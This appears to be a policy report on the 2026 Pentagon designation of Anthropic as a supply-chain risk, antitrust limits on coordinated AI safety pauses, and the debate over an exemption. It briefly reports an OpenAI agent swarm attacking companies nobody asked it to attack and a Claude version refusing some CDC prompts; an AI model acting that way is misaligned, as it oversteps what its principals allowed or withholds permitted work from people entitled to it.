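Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that "manipulate" refers to deliberately deceptive acts, not to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The two decisions are compatible because they interpret different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But the courts disagreed about why the department acted. Lin thought the department was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin's explanation better fits the timing and language of the posts. Hegseth's threat of February 24 gives the majority's explanation some support, because he tied it to the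 contract term and made it before Amodei publicly refused, though the press had been covering the dispute for weeks.

Anthropic's victory in California did not restore its military business. Michael posted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defense work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling covers the wider measures, including the order to other agencies and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

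On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that they would probably agree to rehear the case. The court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

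### Whether this was pressure against safety work

Limits on use are a form of safety work, so in that sense the answer is yes. The ban on autonomous warfare is an especially clear example, because it rested on Anthropic's finding that its system was not reliable enough for a task in which errors kill people. The surveillance ban also had a technical reason, but it was mainly about civil liberties.

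However, the department did not ask Anthropic to train models faster, test them less or release them sooner. It tests each new Claude model itself before installing it. If Anthropic had accepted every demand, the military would have gained wider use of existing models but would not have received the next one any sooner. The case is therefore strong evidence that officials will punish a lab for limiting how they use its AI, but weak evidence that they would punish one for slowing down.

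One part of the government's argument does concern how labs build models. Its lawyers told Lin's court that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect the company's moral and policy judgements. Labs routinely alter a model's behaviour before release, usually openly, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a standard safety measure. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Because Katsas required no bad motive, a lab that signed an "all lawful uses" contract but trained its model to refuse certain military tasks might still risk the label.

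China played little visible part in the dispute. Neither Hegseth's post of February 27 nor Trump's mentioned it, and the passages of Michael's memo that Lin quoted concern trust and control. Hegseth does regard military AI as a race, and an official could argue that an adversary will not accept limits like Anthropic's on its own weapons. But a government with no foreign rival in AI could have objected just as strongly to a supplier's conditions. The race may have made officials more impatient, yet the case is weak evidence that race framing leads them to act against safety measures.

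### What another lab could infer

A lab watching the dispute would learn that refusing the Pentagon can bring penalties far beyond losing the contract, and that winning in court may not remove them. Anthropic persuaded one judge on nearly every claim and still carries the label. A lab's best response depends on which court read the department's motives correctly. If Judge Lin did, a lab might avoid punishment for a limit by keeping quiet about it, but the public would then lose warnings from the people who know the models best. If the D.C. Circuit did, keeping quiet would not help, because the department would have penalized the refusal alone.

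Henderson warned that a company replacing Anthropic would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a national security threat. OpenAI could find it harder to add a restriction once the military depends on its models than it would have been at the start. A lab with no military customers has less to fear from a lawful designation, though Hegseth's broader ban would have affected any lab whose commercial customers also worked for the Pentagon.

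People in the industry said the penalty would discourage others. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In another brief, 38 people working in AI said the government's actions threatened professional debate about the technology's "catastrophic misuse". Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. All these groups were trying to persuade judges, and described what they feared more than what had already happened.

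The court record shows that customers changed their conduct, but not that another lab dropped a limit because of the label. OpenAI's deal is poor evidence of this because Hegseth had said three days earlier that his other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so they may have had no similar limits to drop. Anthropic kept both of its bans. It loosened its policy on delaying dangerous models in the same weeks, but that policy covers development and release, and Lin's account of the dispute does not link the dispute to the policy change.

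A lab that gave in could simply leave a restriction out of its next contract, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of whether the label worked as a deterrent.

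## What antitrust law says about safety agreements between labs

In 2026 the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, replied that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal. Labs that want to slow down together probably need a binding agreement, because a nonbinding promise fails in the simplest model of a race. But American judges are especially suspicious of binding agreements between competitors.

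### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

A violation requires an agreement between at least two independent parties. A company that decides alone to produce less does not violate Section 1, even if its customers suffer. Rivals that merely watch one another and behave alike do not violate it either. The Supreme Court relied on that rule in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a case about telephone companies that stayed out of each other's territories.

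A court can infer an agreement from what companies said to each other and then did, even if they wrote nothing down. In criminal cases about price fixing and similar deals, the agreement itself is the offence, according to a Justice Department manual quoted in Felstead's longer paper. Two labs that agreed to a pause and then ignored it might therefore still have broken the law.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without hearing the reasons for them. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, which means making, developing or selling less. If every bakery in a town agrees to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread rises much as it would if they had agreed to raise it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements outright "because the probability that these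 practices are anticompetitive is so high".

In that case, however, the Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, meaning it weighed the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Court chose the rule of reason because colleges cannot play each other at all unless they agree on some rules, but it still struck down the television limits. Labs would find it hard to use the same exception, because a lab can build and sell a model without any agreement with its rivals. They could also argue that judges have no experience with safety pauses, another reason courts sometimes give for not applying the per se rule.

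Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, but an agreement between labs to pause development could still be illegal under that standard. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was good for the country, and that judges could not make an exception because an industry believed competition was harmful in its own case.

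A lab that defended a pause by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would be repeating the engineers' argument. One of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 thought the decision arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The expert also worried that an exception for safety would lead to exceptions for many other social goals.

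A lab would do better to argue that an agreement improves its products. Joint testing can make models more reliable, which customers value. The argument is much weaker for a pause, which gives customers nothing new while it lasts. Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, so the labs would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger.

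### Who can sue

Besides the Justice Department and the FTC, state attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents or enforce their own states' antitrust laws. Customers and competitors can sue too, and private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases. Those who win damages collect three times their proven loss, so an agreement that cost subscribers $100 million could cost the labs $300 million.

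Federal officials have not seemed eager to pursue AI companies. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council said in March 2026 that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in the AI market, according to Bloomberg Law. But he was talking about a market in which labs keep overtaking each other, and a pause would stop them from doing so.

The labs could not rely on federal goodwill, because states can pursue antitrust cases without the Justice Department and a later administration could take a different view of a pause. In early 2026 the Justice Department settled a monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. A group of states continued the case, and in April a federal jury found that the company had broken the law (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

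### From a lone pause to a signed one

The most developed proposal for a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* sets out five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and withholds related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
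4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume work once they have met set safety thresholds.

The third step causes most of the legal trouble, because one lab's failed test takes another lab's product off the market. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract between the labs, separate contracts with a common auditor, or a legal requirement. Felstead analysed the antitrust risk of each. The table adds three other things that labs have done. Its predictions of how a court would treat each entry are based on older cases from other industries.

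| What the labs do | Have rivals agreed on anything? | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One lab pauses alone | No | Lawful |
| Rivals publicly endorse the same slowdown | Not by their statements alone | Lawful, unless other evidence points to a deal |
| Labs test each other's models | Yes, to run tests | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Labs share data on Chinese copying | Yes, to exchange information | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
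| Each lab hires a common auditor who can trigger pauses | Probably, through linked contracts | Uncertain |
| Labs sign a pause | Yes, to limit output | Serious risk of per se condemnation |
| A statute orders a pause | No | Lawful |

A lab that pauses development on its own doesn't violate Section 1, but it can lose that protection by involving a rival. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But it could hardly assist a competitor without that competitor's consent, and the two would then have an agreement under which one of them stops making a product.

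Several chief executives publicly backed a slowdown in September 2026. If each lab then slowed down for its own reasons, that would be lawful parallel conduct. The executives' statements could still help a plaintiff, because a promise to slow down if others do is something like an offer, and a rival who publicly agrees may seem to accept it. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in the subscribers' lawsuit relies on public remarks of this kind.

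Private meetings add to the risk. That month, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Talks about safety are not an agreement to slow down, but a plaintiff suing rivals that all slowed down has a stronger case if it can show that they met first.

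In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety evaluations on the other's publicly released models. Neither promised to delay or withhold anything, and both learned about flaws they could fix. A court would probably weigh this kind of testing under the rule of reason and uphold it.

Tests of unreleased models would be riskier, since they could show a rival what a lab plans to sell and roughly when. Competitors who know each other's plans can avoid competing without agreeing to do so. Labs could reduce this risk by giving the models to a separate testing team that keeps the results from product staff.

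In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about Chinese attempts to copy their models by distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Useful data includes the network addresses behind suspicious accounts and patterns in their behaviour. None of it concerns prices or release dates, so the exchange is probably lawful. A joint decision to refuse certain customers would be harder to defend, because it could amount to a boycott.

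Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to address the arrangement when Semafor asked about it on April 16, beyond saying that the division monitors such things in AI. He was open to "creative solutions" but said that his division also had to crack down on unlawful collaboration.

A week later the White House was more encouraging. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote in a memo that the administration would help companies coordinate against distillation, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group. Competition with China therefore made officials more willing to support this kind of cooperation between labs, but a White House memo does not bind the courts.

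It would not protect labs that went further and limited their own products to keep them from Chinese companies. Just Security considers a plan in which labs first release powerful models only to trusted partners, to delay copying. If several labs have comparable models, all of them must hold back, because a Chinese developer needs to copy only one. That would be a coordinated limit on sales, which a court might hold illegal per se. Labs would run a similar risk by agreeing to give the government more than the 30 days of early access that Trump's June order invites. Neither a national security purpose nor the government's approval would by itself make such an agreement lawful.

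Suppose each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that a rival's similar model has failed. The labs have signed nothing with each other, but the contracts make sense only if every lab expects the others to sign. If a court finds that the parties shared this understanding, lawyers call the arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

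Felstead thinks the labs would have at least an arguable case for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests left no room for discretion. Their case would be stronger if the auditor could pause only the lab whose own model had failed, because no lab's result would then restrict another's output. But a lab that failed would fall behind rivals that passed, so it would have more reason to resist the auditor's findings.

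A contract in which labs agree to pause developing or releasing models is, in form, an agreement to restrict output. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn it per se. To avoid that, the labs would have to persuade the judge to use the rule of reason, and then show a benefit to competition large enough to outweigh months without new products.

The details of an agreement could still matter. A two-month pause on one type of model after a failed test is easier to defend than an open-ended limit on all new capabilities, because it addresses a specific danger and leaves the labs competing on everything else. Publishing the agreement would also make it look less like a secret cartel, which probably makes criminal charges unlikely, but it would do little to discourage civil suits.

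If Congress required developers to pause when their models reached a specified level of danger, labs that obeyed would not be conspiring. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The features that make a pause work

Labs cannot easily avoid the legal risk by designing a pause better. Felstead points out that an effective pause needs commitments, notices to other labs, verification and consequences for leaving, and that each of these also helps to prove an agreement. The commitments are the agreement itself, and the notices are messages between competitors about unreleased products. Verification lets each lab check that its rivals are holding back, and consequences for leaving show that the members considered themselves bound. Lawyers suing a price-fixing cartel look for much the same evidence, because a cartel also has to catch and punish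 members who cheat.

A pause without these features is safer in court but, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests, less likely to last. A purely voluntary appeal failed in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. None could be confident that the others would follow, though some may have disagreed with the letter.

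The law therefore most restricts agreements that could change how fast the labs build AI. It leaves much more room for testing and sharing information, which make development safer without necessarily slowing it down. A government could provide the missing commitments and penalties by passing a statute or approving an agreement in advance.

### Existing lawful routes

American law already gives competitors several ways to work together, though few of them could cover an agreement to slow AI development. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing options leave labs more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

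Antitrust law allows rival labs to lobby together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by jointly campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers. Labs may therefore draft a bill that would force all of them to slow down, and ask Congress to pass it. The ruling does not protect a private deal to slow down while they wait for Congress to act.

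Labs can also write safety standards through a standards organisation. Under a 2004 law, courts judge the organisation's standards work by the rule of reason, but the law does not give the same protection to participating companies. Felstead raises the possibility that a common auditor could qualify as such an organisation. A standard for testing models before release would be fairly easy to defend, but one that capped their capabilities or set their release dates would look like an output restriction.

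The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection for joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after supporters argued that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. A court must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. Members that notify the Justice Department and the FTC also risk paying only a plaintiff's actual loss, not triple that amount. Two labs that signed a contract to develop tests for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify.

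The act would not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and most agreements that restrict a member's other research. Felstead proposes an amendment for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. The act is also poorly suited to urgent work, because it protects people who make or carry out a contract. Researchers who find a flaw that affects a rival's model may need to call that rival the same day, which may leave no time to agree on a contract.

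Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Labs could submit a plan for a slowdown, and a favourable letter would reassure them about the department's current intentions. But the department could still change its mind, and states and private plaintiffs could sue anyway. The process often takes months. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided it because an inconclusive answer would leave them worse off and more likely to be investigated. They have instead asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360.

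Of existing laws, the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, comes closest to covering a slowdown. Another part of the act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defense, including some that would normally violate antitrust law, according to Mercatus Center researchers. Companies that carry out an approved agreement have a legal defense if someone sues them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical equipment suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

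To use the act for a slowdown, a president would have to decide that slower AI development helps national defense. An official who thinks the country must outrun China would probably conclude the opposite, but might readily approve a joint plan to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Race framing could therefore determine which agreements receive protection, even though Section 1 does not mention China.

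### The inquiry into new guidelines

For most of this century, companies could also consult the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000. The guidelines did not bind courts, but they described how the agencies would assess a joint project. They included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies were very unlikely to challenge. One zone covered joint research in fields with at least three other independent research efforts.

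With five frontier labs in the market, a joint research project between two could have fitted within that zone, but one involving all five could not. The zones also excluded agreements that are illegal per se, so they would have offered little protection to an agreement to pause.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said the text was out of date and did not address technologies such as AI, but they offered no replacement. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

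On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*, described the aim as up-to-date guidance that would build on the 2000 text. The agencies later extended the comment deadline to May 21, according to the law firm Pillsbury. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those who asked for guidance on AI.

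Some people who generally dislike regulation supported these requests. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security, meaning that the agencies would promise not to challenge such work. It argued that industry-led cooperation would reduce the need for heavy-handed rules. It also noted that the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information deals with technical data such as the signatures of known threats. That statement does not clearly cover ways of tricking an AI model into ignoring its safeguards.

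New guidelines might still not protect an agreement to slow down. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC whose comments the institute quotes, would deny the safe harbour to "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation". An agreement between labs simply to stop releasing models would probably fall into that group. Felstead wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, which would let the labs defend it but not guarantee that they would win.

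The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In August, Just Security reported that the agencies had issued no guidance on cooperation over AI security risks, and in November, most of the Chamber's experts were still asking for some.

### Whether legal fear has stopped any safety work

The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that the forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and that, because of antitrust concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" (quoted in Just Security).

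Distillation is both a safety problem and a commercial one. Copied models can lack the original's safeguards (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*), and criminals can then use them freely. Copied models also take customers from the lab that built the original. Meserole's account shows that lawyers can keep labs from working together even when cooperation would protect their revenue, but not that lawyers have stopped work on keeping AI under human control.

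The evidence on other safety work is less direct. Anthropic has asked for antitrust guidance since 2023. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say, off the record, that their companies' lawyers are a central reason the companies do not cooperate more. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to public models because they feared regulators. Both companies also had trade secrets to protect, which would explain the same choice.

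Antitrust concerns have discouraged lawful cooperation before, in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about hacking threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that the law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing, and in 2015 Congress added an exemption. AI labs have similar lawyers and face the same triple damages, so it is quite plausible that they also hold back from lawful cooperation.

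Still, the labs have cooperated a good deal without an antitrust exemption. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing includes Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, even though some antitrust experts think the coalition risks violating Section 1. OpenAI and its two main rivals held their safety talks in 2026 while the law was still uncertain. Felstead concedes that most safety collaboration would probably survive a legal challenge.

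Many of the people who describe the fear of antitrust liability also have a stake in the proposed exemption. The Just Security article recommends an exemption bill that its writers helped to develop, and it discloses that connection. Such a bill would give labs legal protection even if current law has not stopped them from doing anything. The article also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. SpaceXAI has not joined the Frontier Model Forum, though six other large companies evidently decided that they could lawfully join.

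Legal doubt has probably delayed or narrowed some exchanges of information, and clearer guidance would help with those. There is much less evidence that it has prevented a slowdown in AI development. Lawyers have better grounds to object to a signed agreement to pause than to a joint test, but no lab is known to have had such an agreement ready and then had its lawyers block it. A group of labs could show that the law was the obstacle by sending the Justice Department a specific plan for a pause and publishing the response.

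## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for slowing down

Between June and September 2026, leaders of the frontier labs went from wanting the option of a slowdown to asking the US government for legal permission to arrange one. As far as is publicly known, no group of them had drafted an agreement before they asked. Officials had no specific plan to assess, and their replies were mostly about the companies' motives.

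### The June essay and the July letter

On June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned in the Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. As evidence, they reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and a typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They conceded that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

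Their evidence that Claude can decide what to research was weaker. They took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude could already speed up research a great deal, but people still had to direct it.

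Favaro and Clark thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They said a pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what starts a pause and what ends it. They expected cheating to be harder to detect than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. They did not list antitrust law as an obstacle, but Felstead raised it later that month.

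The next request came on July 28, when 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which later passed 1,200 signatures. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

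Meta's leaders disagreed. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He said controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". An antitrust exemption would let companies make an agreement but could not force a reluctant company such as Meta to join.

### Amodei's request in September

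Amodei went further on September 12, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to act now because AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had asked it to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

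By pacing he did not mean a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

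Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its competitors. The antitrust problem arises when the labs coordinate. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety, and wrote that governments need to permit these talks but not take part in them (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

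His rivals responded warmly. Sam Altman wrote the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, though this promise did not limit how fast OpenAI would improve its models. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the call, according to Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*.

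### Permission to talk or permission to slow down

The labs' supporters and critics were often discussing different requests. In September, Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for conversations. On October 7, Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about "a broad exemption from antitrust liability" that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

An antitrust waiver that covered only conversations would reassure the labs' lawyers about the meetings, but the labs would still risk antitrust liability if they then agreed to slow down. A waiver that also covered the slowdown would remove that risk, but it would hardly be narrow, because it would let the companies with the best models decide together how fast those models improve. Someone could therefore defend permission to talk as a modest clarification of the law and still oppose permission to slow down as a licence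 for a cartel.

Even a broad American exemption would not have protected labs that sell in Europe from a case by the European Commission. Constantin reports that the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only informal safe harbour it has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

### How officials replied

On September 15, at a Georgetown University event, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of the administration's view. He said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". In his view, they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He did not name Anthropic. He described the remarks as his personal opinion and noted that Trump would set federal AI policy (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair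 suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Ferguson objected to Amodei requesting both an antitrust exemption and new rules. A company that requested only the exemption would avoid part of this criticism.

David Sacks accepted that a lab might want to be careful and told the labs to do so without anyone's permission. He had left his post as Trump's AI adviser by then, so his answer did not commit the government. It also did not address the labs' main difficulty, since they already had the right to slow down alone and were asking about slowing down together.

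Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption, while other senators tried to add one to the annual defense bill. Chen reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition. Their position matters more than most because they can enforce antitrust law themselves, whatever the Justice Department decides.

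On the scale of government pressure that runs from criticism to penalties, these responses are mostly near the mild end.

| Response | Who gave it | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Labs need no permission to slow down | David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | Criticism |
| "Everyone should be deeply suspicious" | The FTC's chairman, speaking personally | Criticism |
| "There is no world" in which he would grant an exemption | Senator Hawley | Refusal of protection, by one legislator |
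| Congress should not shield leading companies | 26 state attorneys general | Opposition to protection |
| The request is "moat-digging" | The Trump administration, as Law360 reported | Criticism that implies a refusal |
| A lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement | Four consumers | Not government pressure |

None of the remarks in the table is a threat to prosecute. Ferguson did not announce an investigation, and only the Justice Department, not the FTC, can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act. The acting head of the department's antitrust division spoke in April of cracking down on unlawful collaboration, but that was a general policy statement, made five months before Amodei asked for a waiver.

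Still, a company's lawyers would pay attention to Ferguson. A senator's opposition to an exemption leaves the law as it was, but when the head of an enforcement agency says that a request makes him suspicious, he also gives lawyers some idea of how he might treat the companies if they went ahead. Labs could reasonably become more cautious after his speech, even though he threatened nothing.

### The consumers' lawsuit

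On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The case is a class action, meaning the four want to represent other customers too. They are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

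The theory is that customers lose when rivals stop competing. A subscriber who pays the same monthly fee for a model that improves more slowly gets less for the money, much as if the price had gone up.

The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, Stan reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as the acceptance. Two days later, Altman said his company would not wait for Congress to act or for the labs to get an exemption. A day after that, Chris Lehane disclosed that OpenAI had spent several weeks working on safety with Anthropic and Google.

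The plaintiffs also cite the labs' request for a waiver as evidence against them. They argue that the labs showed they understood their conduct as coordination when they asked whether it was lawful, and showed intent when they went ahead without an answer. The plaintiffs point out that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the labs to slow down.

They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so they need not prove what Amodei or Altman really believes, and the labs could not win merely by showing that their concerns were sincere.

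The public statements do not prove an agreement, however. To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs need facts that make an agreement plausible, and the labs can interpret the same remarks differently. Amodei wrote that some coordination would need government support, which suggests he did not think the labs had already arranged it. Altman's refusal to wait could mean that OpenAI would act alone, and his specific promise, to let in evaluators, does not reduce anyone's output. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, but rivals can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to build.

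The plaintiffs would also have to show how much the slowdown harmed them. They would need to estimate how good the models would have become without it, which is much harder than comparing two prices.

If courts accept that asking for permission is evidence of guilt, companies will have a reason not to ask. The public would then learn less about what the labs were planning. The labs can argue that asking the government for a waiver is a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects.

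### Whether an exemption would make a slowdown work

The case for an exemption rests on the claim that extra time would make AI safer, and many of the critics accept at least part of that claim. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, and the 26 attorneys general want safety laws. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not do much of what now worries him. Studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so researchers could use a delay to do that work.

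The first disagreement is over whether the labs need each other's consent to stop. "It is their company. They could just stop," the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the July letter. Favaro and Clark agree that one lab could stop immediately, but argue that this would accomplish much less, because it would change which lab was in front without giving society the wider deliberation they want.

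The labs' actions in September suggest that the answer depends on how much a lab gives up by adopting the measure. Anthropic promised on its own to give evaluators access, and OpenAI matched the promise within a day, without any exemption. Giving a few outsiders desks and laptops is cheap for companies of this size. A lasting limit on how fast a lab improves its models could make it lose the lead, and a rival has much less reason to copy such a limit.

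Amodei also relies on the embedded evaluators to verify that labs keep to an agreement after signing it. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors and backs that requirement with the threat of heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, where he says even entry-level jobs are advertised at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earned the same, the money would come from funders with a stake in Anthropic's success.

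Karpf thinks the result would probably resemble the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Amodei suggested the research group METR as an evaluator, but Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Anthropic has answered part of this criticism by giving its evaluators the right to publish what they find. A damaging report would be hard for the company to ignore, and rivals could read it too. But evaluators would still need a company's permission to work on its premises. This would matter more under an exemption, because if evaluators could not detect cheating, the labs might get legal protection for cooperating on business matters while secretly training models as fast as before. A government that granted an exemption would therefore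 have good reason to choose and pay the evaluators itself.

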